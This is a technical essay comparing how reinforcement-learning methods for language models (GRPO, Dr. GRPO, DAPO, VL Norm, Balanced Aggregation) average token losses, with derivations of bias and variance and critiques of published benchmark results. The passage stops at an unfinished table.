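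For example, with groups of two in the three-episode task, a group provides a learning signal only if it contains one success and one failure. In these groups, the failure is paired with the quick success half the time, for a total of 600 tokens, and with the slow success the other half, for a total of 1,400. Constant normalization divides both kinds of group by the same constant. Token averaging divides the first by 600 and the second by 1,400, so the quick success gains 7/3 times as much as the slow one.

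The proof fails at the step $\mathbb{E}[R_jS_i]=\mathbb{E}[R_j]\,\mathbb{E}[S_i]$. The random denominator contains $L_i$, which is related to $S_i$, so the expectation no longer splits into a product.

When the denominator covers more episodes, a single episode changes it less, so the bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of episodes. With 16 episodes, the quick success gains about 11 percent more than the slow one, and with 512 about 0.3 percent more. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, likewise distinguishes consistency from unbiasedness when dividing by a different scale that all samples in a batch share. The division is consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as the batch grows, but it is not exactly unbiased for a finite batch.

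DAPO's updates contain 512 episodes in groups of 16. If the program divides by the token count of the whole batch, the bias within a task is negligible for most purposes, but if it divides within each group and then averages the groups, the 11 percent bias remains however many groups there are.

### Division by the standard deviation

For rewards of 1 and 0, dividing by the group's standard deviation does not change the expected direction for a single task, provided the lengths carry a constant weight. Let $J_x$ be the success rate on task $x$. Since $\nabla J_x=\mathbb{E}[RS]$ and only successes contribute, the average score of a successful episode is $\nabla J_x/J_x$. The overall average score is zero, so the average score of a failure is $-\nabla J_x/(1-J_x)$. Both are multiples of $\nabla J_x$. The standard deviation depends only on how many episodes succeeded, so dividing by it can change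 the size of the expected update but not its direction.

The amount of stretching differs between tasks, which biases the rule. With $k$ successes in a group of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is largest when the group is evenly split. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* points out that the standard deviation already sets the size of the update before any division. Dividing by it gives every mixed group advantages of the same typical size.

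In large groups, the expected update for task $x$ approaches $\nabla J_x/\sqrt{J_x(1-J_x)}$. The multiplier is 2 for a task that the model solves half the time and about 3.3 for one that it solves 10 or 90 percent of the time. Adding these updates over tasks gives the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[2\arcsin\sqrt{J_x}\big].$$

This function also rises with every task's success rate, but it values a gain from 5 to 10 percent more than a gain from 50 to 55 percent. In this setting the division has a coherent objective, unlike sequence averaging, and someone might prefer that objective. The argument no longer holds when rewards give partial credit instead of marking answers right or wrong, and the division can then also change the direction of the gradient within a task.

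### An impossibility result

Constant normalization is unbiased but gives long episodes a larger total weight, while sequence averaging equalizes the totals but is biased. *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*, a July 2026 preprint by Ding, Zhang and colleagues, claims in its title that no rule can be both unbiased and length-invariant. Schwab describes it as a study of whether gradient correctness and length neutrality are compatible across different classes of policy. The analysis makes explicit assumptions about which behaviours the model can represent (realizability).

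The three-episode task is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a rule multiplies the score of every token in an episode of length $L$ by $f(L)(R-b)$, where $f$ is any positive function and $b$ is less than 1. The rule is length-invariant if $L\,f(L)$ is the same for all lengths, so that episodes with equal advantages get equal total weight.

The two successes can have any two lengths. Because they are equally likely and earn the same reward, an unbiased rule must raise their parameters equally. The updates to the two parameters differ only through $f(L)(1-b)$, so $f$ must take the same value at both lengths. Since the lengths were arbitrary, $f$ must be constant. The total weight $L\,f(L)$ then grows in proportion to length, so the rule is not length-invariant.

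This argument holds only if the model can produce equally rewarded episodes of different lengths and adjust their probabilities separately. If every success had one length and every failure another, sequence averaging would point in the right direction for each task, as shown above. If all episodes had the same length, the conflict would disappear. Ding, Zhang and colleagues argued in an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that responses of different lengths are not inherently comparable. They proposed a framework that trains on pairs of equal length, which changes the samples instead of looking for a better weight.

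How much this impossibility matters depends on whether equal totals are worth having. The argument for them is that a rambling answer shouldn't influence the model more than a concise one just because it has more tokens. Verma takes this view and recommends sequence averaging when responses get longer without getting more accurate. Liu and colleagues define "length bias" differently and recommend abandoning sequence averaging in much the same situation.

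*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) raises a related objection to token averaging. If successes are longer than failures, the total positive weight in a group exceeds the total negative weight, so length affects how strongly the update encourages successes relative to discouraging failures. Sequence averaging restores the balance but gives every episode the same weight regardless of its token count. *Balanced Aggregation* calls both effects biases and considers neither rule fully satisfactory.

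However, an imbalance between positive and negative totals is not a bias by the definition used here. Constant normalization has the same imbalance, yet its expected update is proportional to $\nabla J$. A surplus of positive weight adds nothing to the expected update by itself, because the weights multiply scores, whose expected value is zero.

Constant normalization is already neutral about length in the sense that it favours neither of two routes that are equally likely and equally successful. Sequence averaging equalizes the totals by favouring the short success over the long one, and it discourages a short failure more than a long one. For someone who cares about what the model learns to do, neutrality between equally good routes seems the better property. If short answers are desirable, a developer can subtract a per-token penalty from the reward. Constant normalization then follows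 the gradient of that combined reward, and the size of the penalty explicitly sets the preference for brevity.

### The variance of long episodes

A better justification for equal totals is that they can reduce gradient noise. An unbiased gradient estimate is of limited use if individual updates vary widely, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as a tradeoff that reduces bias but increases gradient variance.

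*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *ΔL Normalization*) analyzes this trade-off and proposes a fourth way to weight episodes. Let $g_i$ be the contribution of episode $i$ before any division by length, which is its advantage times its score. This is a sum of $L_i$ token terms. If these terms were uncorrelated and each had variance $V$, the sum would have variance $V L_i$.

To check this, they sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They computed each response's gradient for the attention matrices in the last layer and measured its squared distance from the mean of all 128 gradients. This squared distance grew roughly in proportion to response length.

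If the variance is $VL_i$, the typical size of an episode's noise is proportional to $\sqrt{L_i}$. Without division by length, a 1,000-token episode contributes about 2.2 times as much noise as a 200-token episode, although its total weight is five times as large. With sequence averaging, it contributes only 0.45 times as much noise. Dividing by the square root of the length would equalize the noise, but none of the three rules does this. "Length-invariant" can therefore mean different things depending on whether one measures weight or noise.

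He and colleagues look for the combination $\sum_i x_i g_i$ with the smallest variance. They treat every $g_i$ as an independent, unbiased estimate of the same gradient $\nabla J$. The combination then has expectation $\nabla J/M$, for some chosen constant $M$, whenever the coefficients add up to $1/M$. The problem becomes

$$\text{minimize}\quad V\sum_i L_i x_i^2\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i=\frac{1}{M}.$$

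At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one episode to another must not reduce the variance, so the derivative $2VL_ix_i$ has to be the same for all episodes. This makes $x_i$ proportional to $1/L_i$, and the constraint fixes the scale:

$$x_i=\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j}.$$

For the group with 1,000, 200, 200 and 600 tokens, the shares are about 8, 39, 39 and 13 percent instead of 25 percent each. The variance is 37 percent lower than with equal coefficients. In practice, the method replaces $1/L_i$ with $1/L_i^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ it reduces to the averaging rule of Dr. GRPO. Compared with $\alpha=1$, intermediate values give more weight to long responses, which may carry more information, but add some variance.

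He and colleagues call the resulting estimate unbiased for every $\alpha$, but their calculation treats the lengths as fixed numbers and takes the coefficients outside the expectation. The model samples the length as part of the episode, so $x_i$ and $g_i$ are related. The calculation would be valid if episodes of every length had the same expected gradient. They don't in the three-episode task, where all the 200-token episodes succeed and all the 400-token ones fail.

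At $\alpha=1$, VL Norm's coefficients within a group are proportional to $1/L_i$, as in sequence averaging, so for any one group the two methods produce updates in the same direction that differ only in size. In large groups, VL Norm would favour the quick success over the slow one by the same factor of about six. By the exact definition, it is a biased method with low variance.

The same assumption affects their analysis of GRPO. With lengths held fixed, the expected GRPO update is a multiple of $\nabla J$, and that multiple shrinks as responses get longer. They warn that this slows learning late in training, but AdamW mostly cancels such gradual shrinkage. Their calculation leaves out the change in the update's direction, which AdamW does not cancel.

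VL Norm could still improve training in practice, and their experiments found that it did. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics and on CountDown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The maximum response length was 3,072 or 8,192 tokens. They report that VL Norm gave more stable training and higher final accuracy than the existing averaging rules across these settings. The largest speed-up came from adding VL Norm to DAPO on CountDown with the 3-billion-parameter model. DAPO alone took 1,000 steps to reach an accuracy of 0.866, while the combination took 375. At step 1,000, the combination was 4.6 percentage points ahead.

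These results show that down-weighting long episodes can help, but they don't establish that lower variance was the reason, because the new coefficients change both the noise and the expected direction of the update relative to DAPO. One way to separate these effects would be to run constant normalization with enough extra episodes per update to match the noise level of the new coefficients.

### Biased and harmful updates

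A biased update can still improve the model. A small step of size $\eta$ along an update $g$ changes the expected reward by about $\eta\,\nabla J\cdot g$, which is positive whenever the angle between $g$ and $\nabla J$ is less than 90 degrees. In the three-episode task, the expected update under sequence averaging is about 23 degrees from $\nabla J$, and a small step along it increases the expected reward 92 percent as much as an equally long step along $\nabla J$. Both steps make the failure less likely, but they distribute the freed probability differently among the successes.

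Schwab derives a sufficient condition for improvement by rewriting the expected update under sequence averaging (without the factor $(G-1)/G$) as

$$\mathbb{E}[w]\,\nabla J+\nabla\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,R).$$

The first term points along the gradient of expected reward, and the second contains all of the bias. As long as the second term is shorter than the first, the angle between the update and the gradient stays below 90 degrees. The harm therefore depends on how quickly the correlation between short episodes and success changes with the parameters, not on the correlation itself.

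Noise enters through the curvature of the expected reward. Let $D=\nabla J\cdot\mathbb{E}[\hat g]$ be the expected slope along the update, $Q=\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2$ its mean squared length including noise, and $K$ a bound on the curvature. A standard argument, which Schwab also uses, guarantees an expected gain of at least

$$\eta D-\tfrac12 K\eta^2 Q.$$

If $D$ is positive, the best step size is $\eta=D/(KQ)$, and the guaranteed gain is then $D^2/(2KQ)$. A rule that lowers $D$ can therefore still increase the guaranteed gain if it reduces $Q$ by a larger percentage than $D^2$. Suppose a biased rule keeps 92 percent of $D$, as in the three-episode task, and cuts $Q$ by 37 percent, as the minimum-variance coefficients would in the group of four if noise made up nearly all of $Q$. Its guaranteed gain would be about a third larger than that of the unbiased rule. The two figures come from different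 examples, but they illustrate how a biased rule could outperform an unbiased one in a fair experiment.

Schwab shows that $D$ can be negative under sequence averaging. When it is, sufficiently small steps lower the expected reward on average, and reducing the noise doesn't change this.

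## How averaging affects response length and accuracy

Much of the debate about averaging rules began with response length. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, responses kept getting longer. Researchers often took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, argue that the averaging rule may have caused part of the growth.

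### Why wrong answers might grow longer

Under sequence averaging, a token's weight is proportional to its advantage divided by the length of its response. Training therefore raises token probabilities more in short correct answers than in long ones, and lowers them less in long wrong answers than in short ones. This makes the model more likely to produce short answers when it is right and long answers when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO can make responses longer, especially wrong ones, without improving the model's reasoning.

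A simplified case shows which parts of this argument follow from the arithmetic. Suppose the model can adjust the probability of each possible response separately, and a small update changes the probability $p_k$ of response $k$ in proportion to $p_k(f_k-\bar f)$. As before, $f_k$ multiplies the response's score, and $\bar f$ is the expected value of $f_k$. This update is a natural-gradient step, which is easier to analyze than the plain gradient steps in the three-episode task. Under sequence averaging, $f_k$ is $(1-J)/L_k$ for a success and $-J/L_k$ for a failure, where $J$ is the success rate.

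Let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the mean lengths of successes and failures, and $h_+$ and $h_-$ their harmonic means. A harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of $1/L$, so short responses influence it most. The mean length of each kind of response then changes in proportion to

$$\Delta m_+=-(1-J)\Big(\frac{m_+}{h_+}-1\Big),\qquad \Delta m_-=J\Big(\frac{m_-}{h_-}-1\Big).$$

The harmonic mean of the lengths is smaller than the ordinary mean unless all the lengths are equal. Successes therefore get shorter and failures get longer, as Liu and colleagues say. Constant normalization changes neither the mean length of successes nor that of failures, because it scales all successes by one factor and all failures by another.

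Real models can't adjust the length of each response separately, because they have no advance information about which answers will be wrong, although they may detect that a question is hard. If a model can't lengthen its wrong answers without also lengthening its correct ones, the pressure to lengthen wrong answers and the pressure to shorten correct ones partly cancel.

*DAPO* similarly argues that sequence averaging gives little weight to each token in a long response. The model therefore learns less from long correct solutions, which may contain reasoning worth learning. It is also penalized only lightly for the gibberish and repeated words that excessively long responses often contain. *DAPO* reports that length and entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) both rose in an unhealthy way as a result. Token averaging reinforces a pattern that raises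 the reward, or suppresses one that lowers it, equally strongly regardless of the response's length.

### What decides the direction of the drift

Other researchers warn that sequence averaging may bias training towards shorter responses. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, a comparison of common training techniques from Alibaba and several universities, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute this risk to the larger updates for short correct answers and the weak penalty on long wrong ones, although the weak penalty would make responses longer.

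The simplified model gives the net effect on the mean length of all responses, including the shift in probability from failures to successes:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L]_{\text{seq}}=J(1-J)\,\mathbb{E}[L]\Big(\frac{1}{h_-}-\frac{1}{h_+}\Big),\qquad \Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L]_{\text{const}}=\frac{J(1-J)}{C}\,(m_+-m_-).$$

Both rules move the mean response length towards that of the successes, but constant normalization compares successes and failures by their ordinary mean lengths, while sequence averaging uses harmonic means. The two comparisons can give different results when length varies much more among successes than among failures, or the reverse.

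Suppose a task has two successes, of 400 and 600 tokens, and two failures, of 200 and 1,800 tokens, all equally likely. The failures are longer on average (1,000 tokens against 500), so constant normalization makes responses shorter. But the failures have a lower harmonic mean length (360 tokens against 480), so sequence averaging makes responses longer. Sequence averaging lowers the probability of the short failure about 22 times as fast as that of the long one. If the long failure were 5,000 tokens long, it would become more likely despite its negative advantage, because it would gain some of the probability that the short failure loses.

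Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found a similar pattern in practice. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with sequence averaging, training was unstable and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones. Training was stable on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning. Early in training with token averaging, the standard deviation of response lengths for the same prompt was 1.10 times the mean in the base model and 0.45 in the distilled one. If lengths followed a lognormal distribution with these spreads, the factor $m/h-1$ would be about six times as large in the base model.

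Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that responses should shrink when most answers are correct, because the preference for short successes would dominate, and grow when most are wrong. But subtracting the group mean prevents the more common kind of answer from dominating. With twelve successes in a group of sixteen, each success has an advantage one third the size of each failure's, so the two totals are equal in magnitude. In the simplified model, $J$ affects the speed of the drift in length but not its direction. Liu, Yin and colleagues also say that positive and negative contributions are generally balanced in GRPO, so its length bias has little effect on training.

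Clipping can upset this balance. GSPO clips whole responses rather than individual tokens, and its usual settings discard more failures than successes. Successes then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones. In the four-response example, removing both failures from the update would turn the increase in mean length under sequence averaging into a decrease of about the same size.

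Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model for text and images, with GRPO and GSPO in otherwise identical settings. Responses grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. Since both methods divide by response length, that division alone can't explain the difference.

Response length also depends on the training data. With GSPO, responses shrank when the team trained on ViRL39K, a set of multimodal questions, but grew when they added DAPO's mathematics problems, which require longer reasoning. If longer answers are more often correct, optimizing for reward makes responses longer under any averaging rule. An experiment therefore has to compare runs on the same data to isolate the rule's effect.

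### The Dr. GRPO experiment

Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH, a dataset of competition problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. They then tested both trained models on five mathematics benchmarks.

Responses initially grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. When the reward gains slowed, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. The difference was similar on a version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B that had received extra pretraining on mathematics. GRPO raised accuracy and length together, which could give the impression that the model was learning to reason at length, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length.

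This is what the length-bias argument predicts, and the length of wrong answers tests it more directly than overall length does. However, the paper plots the results without giving numerical lengths, and it does not report repeated runs. Dr. GRPO also drops the standard deviation, which could affect response length too, since harder questions tend to get longer answers.

In the paper's headline result, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3 percent) in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. SimpleRL-Zero-7B, the next-best model of that size tested with the same 3,000-token limit, solved 8. The models used different training recipes, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging rule either.

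Liu and colleagues' measurements of DeepSeek's own models suggest that the length bias explains only part of the growth in response length. They gave 500 MATH questions to R1-Zero and its base model. Correct answers grew from an average of 621 characters before training to 4,965 after it, and wrong answers grew from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. The bias alone would shorten correct answers, so it is unlikely to be the main reason they grew. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out truncated responses and the two models get different questions wrong.

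### DAPO's series and truncated responses

The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B and added its techniques one at a time, measuring accuracy on AIME 2024 after each addition.

| Training setup | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + masking of truncated responses | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| + token averaging | 42 |
| + discarding groups with equal rewards | 50 |

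Token averaging accounts for 1 of the 20 points, the smallest gain in the series. *DAPO* acknowledges this and recommends token averaging mainly because it made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier.

A gain of one point is also within the noise of the test. The team sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 problems, or 960 in total. Random variation in these answers gives each score a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and the difference between two scores up to 2.3. The actual errors are probably smaller, since a model tends to get some problems right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. But these figures don't include the variation between training runs.

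The order of the additions also matters, because the team had already added two other techniques for overlong responses when it introduced token averaging. DAPO originally gave a negative reward to any response that reached the token limit, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Masking, one of the two techniques, instead removes truncated responses from the loss, so the model learns nothing from them. This change raised the score by 6 points.

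The gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly until it reaches −1 at 20,480. A response of 18,432 tokens, for example, loses half a point of reward. Both techniques act on the longest responses, where the choice between sequence and token averaging matters most. Token averaging might have produced a larger gain if the team had added it first.

A drawback of masking is that it also removes the penalty on long failures. *Tricks or Traps* compares training with and without masking at several token limits. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, masking improved accuracy and shortened responses. With 20,000 tokens, it helped much less and made responses longer. At the higher limit, many of the truncated responses were repetitive text that never reached an end marker. Masking did reduce the proportion of these repetitive responses among the overlong responses of an instruction-tuned model.

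Nohara and colleagues ran into a similar problem with GFPO, a method for shortening responses. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained only on the 8 shortest, but both models they tried wrote longer responses than with DAPO. They suspect that the models no longer received any signal to avoid long wrong answers. This supports the argument in DAPO that training has to penalize long failures, even though masking works against that penalty.

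### Base models and aligned models

*Tricks or Traps* compares sequence and token averaging more directly. It uses the Qwen3-8B base model and an aligned version that had already received further training to follow instructions and reason. The runs sampled 8 responses to each of 128 prompts, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response. The training sets differed in difficulty, and each contained 5,000 mathematics problems. The tests covered six mathematics benchmarks.

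With token averaging, the base model learned faster, reached a higher peak and was more robust, especially on hard problems. The aligned model learned faster and reached higher final accuracy with sequence averaging on most datasets. Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend token averaging for base models and sequence averaging for aligned ones. Their explanation is that aligned models already reason stably, so giving every token equal weight is unnecessary and may do harm.

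The paper doesn't test this explanation separately, and its evidence is weaker for the aligned model. In the baseline experiments, training improved the accuracy of aligned models by only about 2 percent, which leaves little room for one averaging rule to beat another. The results appear as smoothed curves, and the configuration in the appendix lists a single random seed. The shaded bands around the baseline curves show how much accuracy fluctuated within a run, so they don't show how much a second run would have differed.

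The paper also proposes Lite PPO, which combines token averaging with advantages computed from the group's mean reward and the whole batch's standard deviation. On base models, Lite PPO did better than both GRPO and DAPO. DAPO also uses token averaging, so Lite PPO's lead over it must come from something else.

Differences in the spread of response lengths are another possible explanation. If aligned models write responses of more similar length, as the distilled model of Nohara and colleagues did, the two averaging rules give more similar weights, and token averaging would lose most of its advantage. This still wouldn't explain why sequence averaging performed better.

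### Balanced Aggregation

*Balanced Aggregation* attributes the weakness of token averaging to a link between the sign of the advantage and response length. Take a group with $k$ successes and $G-k$ failures. With rewards of 1 and 0, the normalized advantages are

$$\hat A_+=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad \hat A_-=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

Let $\bar\delta_+$ be the average, over all tokens in the successes, of each token's term in the objective after dividing out the advantage. Define $\bar\delta_-$ in the same way for the failures. The successes contain $k\,m_+$ tokens, where $m_+$ is now their mean length in this group, so together they contribute

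$$k\,m_+\,\hat A_+\,\bar\delta_+=\sqrt{k(G-k)}\;m_+\,\bar\delta_+.$$

The same calculation for the failures gives $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,m_-\,\bar\delta_-$. Adding the two and dividing by the total number of tokens $N$ gives the objective under token averaging:

$$J_{\text{tok}}=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\,\big(m_+\,\bar\delta_+-m_-\,\bar\delta_-\big).$$

The number of successes affects the total weights of successes and failures equally, but length does not. If failures are twice as long as successes, they get twice the total weight. *Balanced Aggregation* calls this sign-length coupling. Sequence averaging removes $m_+$ and $m_-$ from the formula by giving every response the same total weight.

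The proposed remedy is to average the successes and failures separately. The program takes the mean over all tokens in the successes and the mean over all tokens in the failures. It then adds them with weights $k/G$ and $(G-k)/G$, the shares of responses of each kind. The result is

$$J_{\text{BA}}=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar\delta_+-\bar\delta_-\big).$$

Each token in a success gets weight $\hat A_+/(G\,m_+)$ and each token in a failure gets $\hat A_-/(G\,m_-)$, where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the mean lengths of all successes and all failures. Sequence averaging uses the same formula but divides by the response's own length instead of the mean. For rewards with partial credit, the method uses a mean length in which responses with larger advantages count more.

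In the earlier group of four coding attempts, the successes had 1,000 and 200 tokens, and the failures had 200 and 600. Each token in a success now gets a weight of about +0.00042, and each token in a failure gets about −0.00063. The successes have a total weight of +0.5 and the failures −0.5, compared with +0.6 and −0.4 under token averaging. The long success still has five times the total weight of the short one.

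Balanced Aggregation has a drawback when all four attempts start with the same token. Under token averaging, the updates to that token cancel out, but under Balanced Aggregation its four weights add up to about −0.0004, so the update lowers the token's probability just because the successful attempts happened to be longer.

As shown earlier, unequal totals don't bias the expected update. In large groups, Balanced Aggregation and token averaging both follow the gradient of expected reward for each task. The methods differ in how noisy their updates are, how they behave in small groups, and how much weight they give to tasks with long answers. If Balanced Aggregation trains better models, the reason is probably one of these differences or the effects of clipping.

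#### The results

The experiments compare all three methods within the DAPO algorithm, leaving everything else unchanged. The team trained two models for 500 steps, with 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per batch. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B was limited to 2,048 tokens per response, and Qwen3-1.7B to 8,192. The training data came from either DAPO's set of about 17,000 mathematics problems or Polaris, which has about 53,000.

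The table shows percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark. "Accuracy" is the average over eight answers per problem, and "best of 8" counts a problem as solved if any of the eight is correct. The peak is the highest value during training.

| Data and model | Averaging | Peak accuracy | Peak best of 8 | Final accuracy | Final best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
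| DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sequence | 35.78 | 48.21 | 34.46 | 45.98 |
| | Token | 35.95 | 48.69 | 33.64 | 44.34 |
| | Balanced | 36.34 | 48.96 | 34.24 | 46.27 |
| DAPO, Qwen3-1.7B | Sequence | 49.47 | 59.90 | 44.81 | 55.22 |
| | Token | 48.76 | 60.58 | 43.60 | 56.08 |
| | Balanced | 49.28 | 60.86 | 46.95 | 58.61 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sequence | 34.05 | 46.97 | 31.72 | 43.60 |
| | Token | 35.39 | 47.68 | 32.92 | 45.27 |
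| | Balanced | 34.23 | 47.50 | 33.19 | 44.43 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | Sequence | 48.12 | 59.50 | 46.14 | 57.30 |
| | Token | 48.42 | 60.53 | 43.49 | 55.57 |
| | Balanced | 48.79 | 60.94 | 46.40 | 55.50 |

Balanced Aggregation has the best result in 10 of the 16 comparisons. Sequence averaging is best in three, and token averaging is best in another three, all with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Polaris. Balanced Aggregation has the lowest final best-of-8 score for Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris.

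Balanced Aggregation reaches higher final accuracy than token averaging in all four settings, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. Accuracy falls by an average of 3.7 points between its peak and the last step with token averaging, compared with 2.6 with sequence averaging and 2.0 with Balanced Aggregation.

The paper also says that token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sequence averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B. Token averaging does beat sequence averaging in six of eight comparisons on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but each wins four on Qwen3-1.7B. On that model, sequence averaging has a consistent advantage only in final accuracy, which agrees with what *Tricks or Traps* found for an aligned model.

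To explain the difference, the team tracked response lengths during training. Lengths varied more in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which should make sequence averaging less suitable for it. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger length gap between successful and failed responses, which should make token averaging less suitable. These measurements fit the theory, but with only two models, many other differences between them could explain the result equally well.

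The paper presents the loss curves as further support. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the loss under token averaging stayed far above zero because failed responses were longer than successful ones, while the losses under sequence averaging and Balanced Aggregation stayed close to zero. But at the first update after sampling, those two losses are zero by construction, so a flat curve is not evidence of better training. Token averaging also usually did better than sequence averaging on this model, despite its higher loss.

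#### Are the differences larger than the noise?

*Balanced Aggregation* reports no repeated runs or error bars, but we can estimate part of the noise from the benchmark sizes. Two of the six benchmarks are AIME sets with 30 problems each. With eight samples per problem, each AIME score is an average over 240 answers, and randomness in sampling those answers gives it a standard error of up to 3.2 points. This noise in the two AIME sets alone can give the difference between two models' six-benchmark averages a standard error of up to 1.1 points.

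Balanced Aggregation is within 0.4 points of the better of the other two rules in six of the eight accuracy comparisons (peak and final accuracy in four settings). Differences that small could easily be due to chance. In the remaining two comparisons, it is 2.1 points higher in final accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO's data and 1.2 points lower in peak accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Polaris.

Results can also vary greatly between training runs. When Nohara and colleagues trained a model with a length penalty, one run failed after a sudden numerical mismatch between the software that generated the responses and the software that updated the model. They restarted it from scratch with the same configuration, and it finished normally. If a single run can fail or succeed by chance, a two-point lead in one run is weak evidence for an averaging rule. Balanced Aggregation's consistent lead over token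 averaging at the last step is more encouraging, but it rests on four settings with one reported result each.

### Multiplying the loss by length

GSPO's ratio for a whole response is the geometric mean of the response's token ratios, so the gradient contains a factor of $1/L_i$. LUSPO, a modification of GSPO by Liu, Yin and colleagues, cancels this factor by multiplying each response's loss by $L_i$. When the response's ratio is 1, each token's weight is $\hat A_i/G$, as in constant normalization with $C=1$.

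LUSPO reportedly made responses grow faster during training and improved accuracy. On AIME 2024, it was up to 2.9% more accurate than GSPO with Qwen2.5-7B-Base and up to 6.9% more accurate with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. If these are percentage points, they correspond to about one and two of the 30 problems. On MathVista-Mini, a benchmark of math problems with images, LUSPO was up to 0.5% ahead of GSPO and 1.6% ahead of GRPO. Another method, λ-GRPO, learns how strongly a token's weight should depend on response length instead of fixing it in advance.

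### When longer responses help

When an averaging rule changes response length, the effect on accuracy depends on how long the responses already are. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with length penalties of different strengths, and in many cases accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 percent on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens. With token averaging and no penalty, it wrote more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5 percent. On the harder AIME 2025, however, both Qwen3 models were still becoming more accurate at the longest lengths tested.

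The most common answer to each problem kept getting more accurate as responses grew longer, even where average accuracy had levelled off or fallen. Longer reasoning led the models to the correct answer on more problems, but individual attempts also differed from that answer more often. A drift towards longer responses could therefore make a single attempt less accurate while making a majority vote over many attempts more accurate.

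## How much reinforcement setup steps receive in a successful episode

In the group of four coding attempts, the long success used 800 of its 1,000 tokens for setup. Sequence averaging gives each of those setup tokens a weight of 0.00025, the same as later tokens in the episode and a fifth of the weight of each token in the shorter success. Compared with an unbiased update, this weight can be too small or too large, depending on the lengths of the other attempts.

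### Later steps of the same episode

When a program trains on the whole episode as one sequence, each of the three rules gives every token in the episode equal weight. Averaging therefore doesn't shift credit between early and late steps, but it can if the program splits the episode into turns.

The setup has 80 percent of the episode's weight only because it has 800 tokens, while the finish, which contains the fix, has 200. Any dilution in this sense affects the finish.

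He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "diluting" in this way in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, which studies agents that write out their reasoning before each action. Before training, only 3 to 15 percent of the generated tokens belonged to actions, depending on the model and the environment, so reasoning receives most of the weight. Their method lowers the weight of reasoning tokens and gives extra weight to action tokens where a frozen copy of the model is uncertain. It then divides by the sum of the new weights, so the total weight stays the same.

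With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate of fully correct purchases in a simulated online shop rose from 22.7 to 36.7 percent. With GRPO, the average gain across the experiments was 34.6 percentage points. Equal weights within an episode can therefore be a poor choice. However, the method distinguishes reasoning from actions but does not distinguish setup steps from later ones, so the command that installs a missing package gains weight along with the command that edits the file.

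*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes the link between an action's weight and its length by first averaging over the tokens within each action. If the setup had four long actions and the finish had four short ones, all with equal credit, each phase would get half the weight, instead of 80 percent for the setup and 20 percent for the finish. The full method also estimates a separate credit for each action, which accounts for most of the improvement in the paper's ablations.

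### A shorter success

Token by token, the setup has less weight than the 200-token success only under sequence averaging.

In total, though, the 800 setup tokens have a weight of 0.20 under sequence averaging, almost as much as the 0.25 of the entire short success. Under the other two rules, the setup has four times the total weight of the short success. The setup's share of the group's absolute weight (the sum of all weights with the minus signs removed) is 20 percent under sequence averaging and 40 percent under the other two rules.

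The table shows how these figures change with the length of the setup when the finish stays at 200 tokens and the other three attempts are unchanged. Each cell gives the total weight of the setup, then that of the finish. As before, the advantages are ±0.5 for constant normalization and ±1 for the other rules, and $C$ is 1,000, so the weights are comparable only within a column.

| Setup tokens | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Constant normalization |
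|---|---|---|---|
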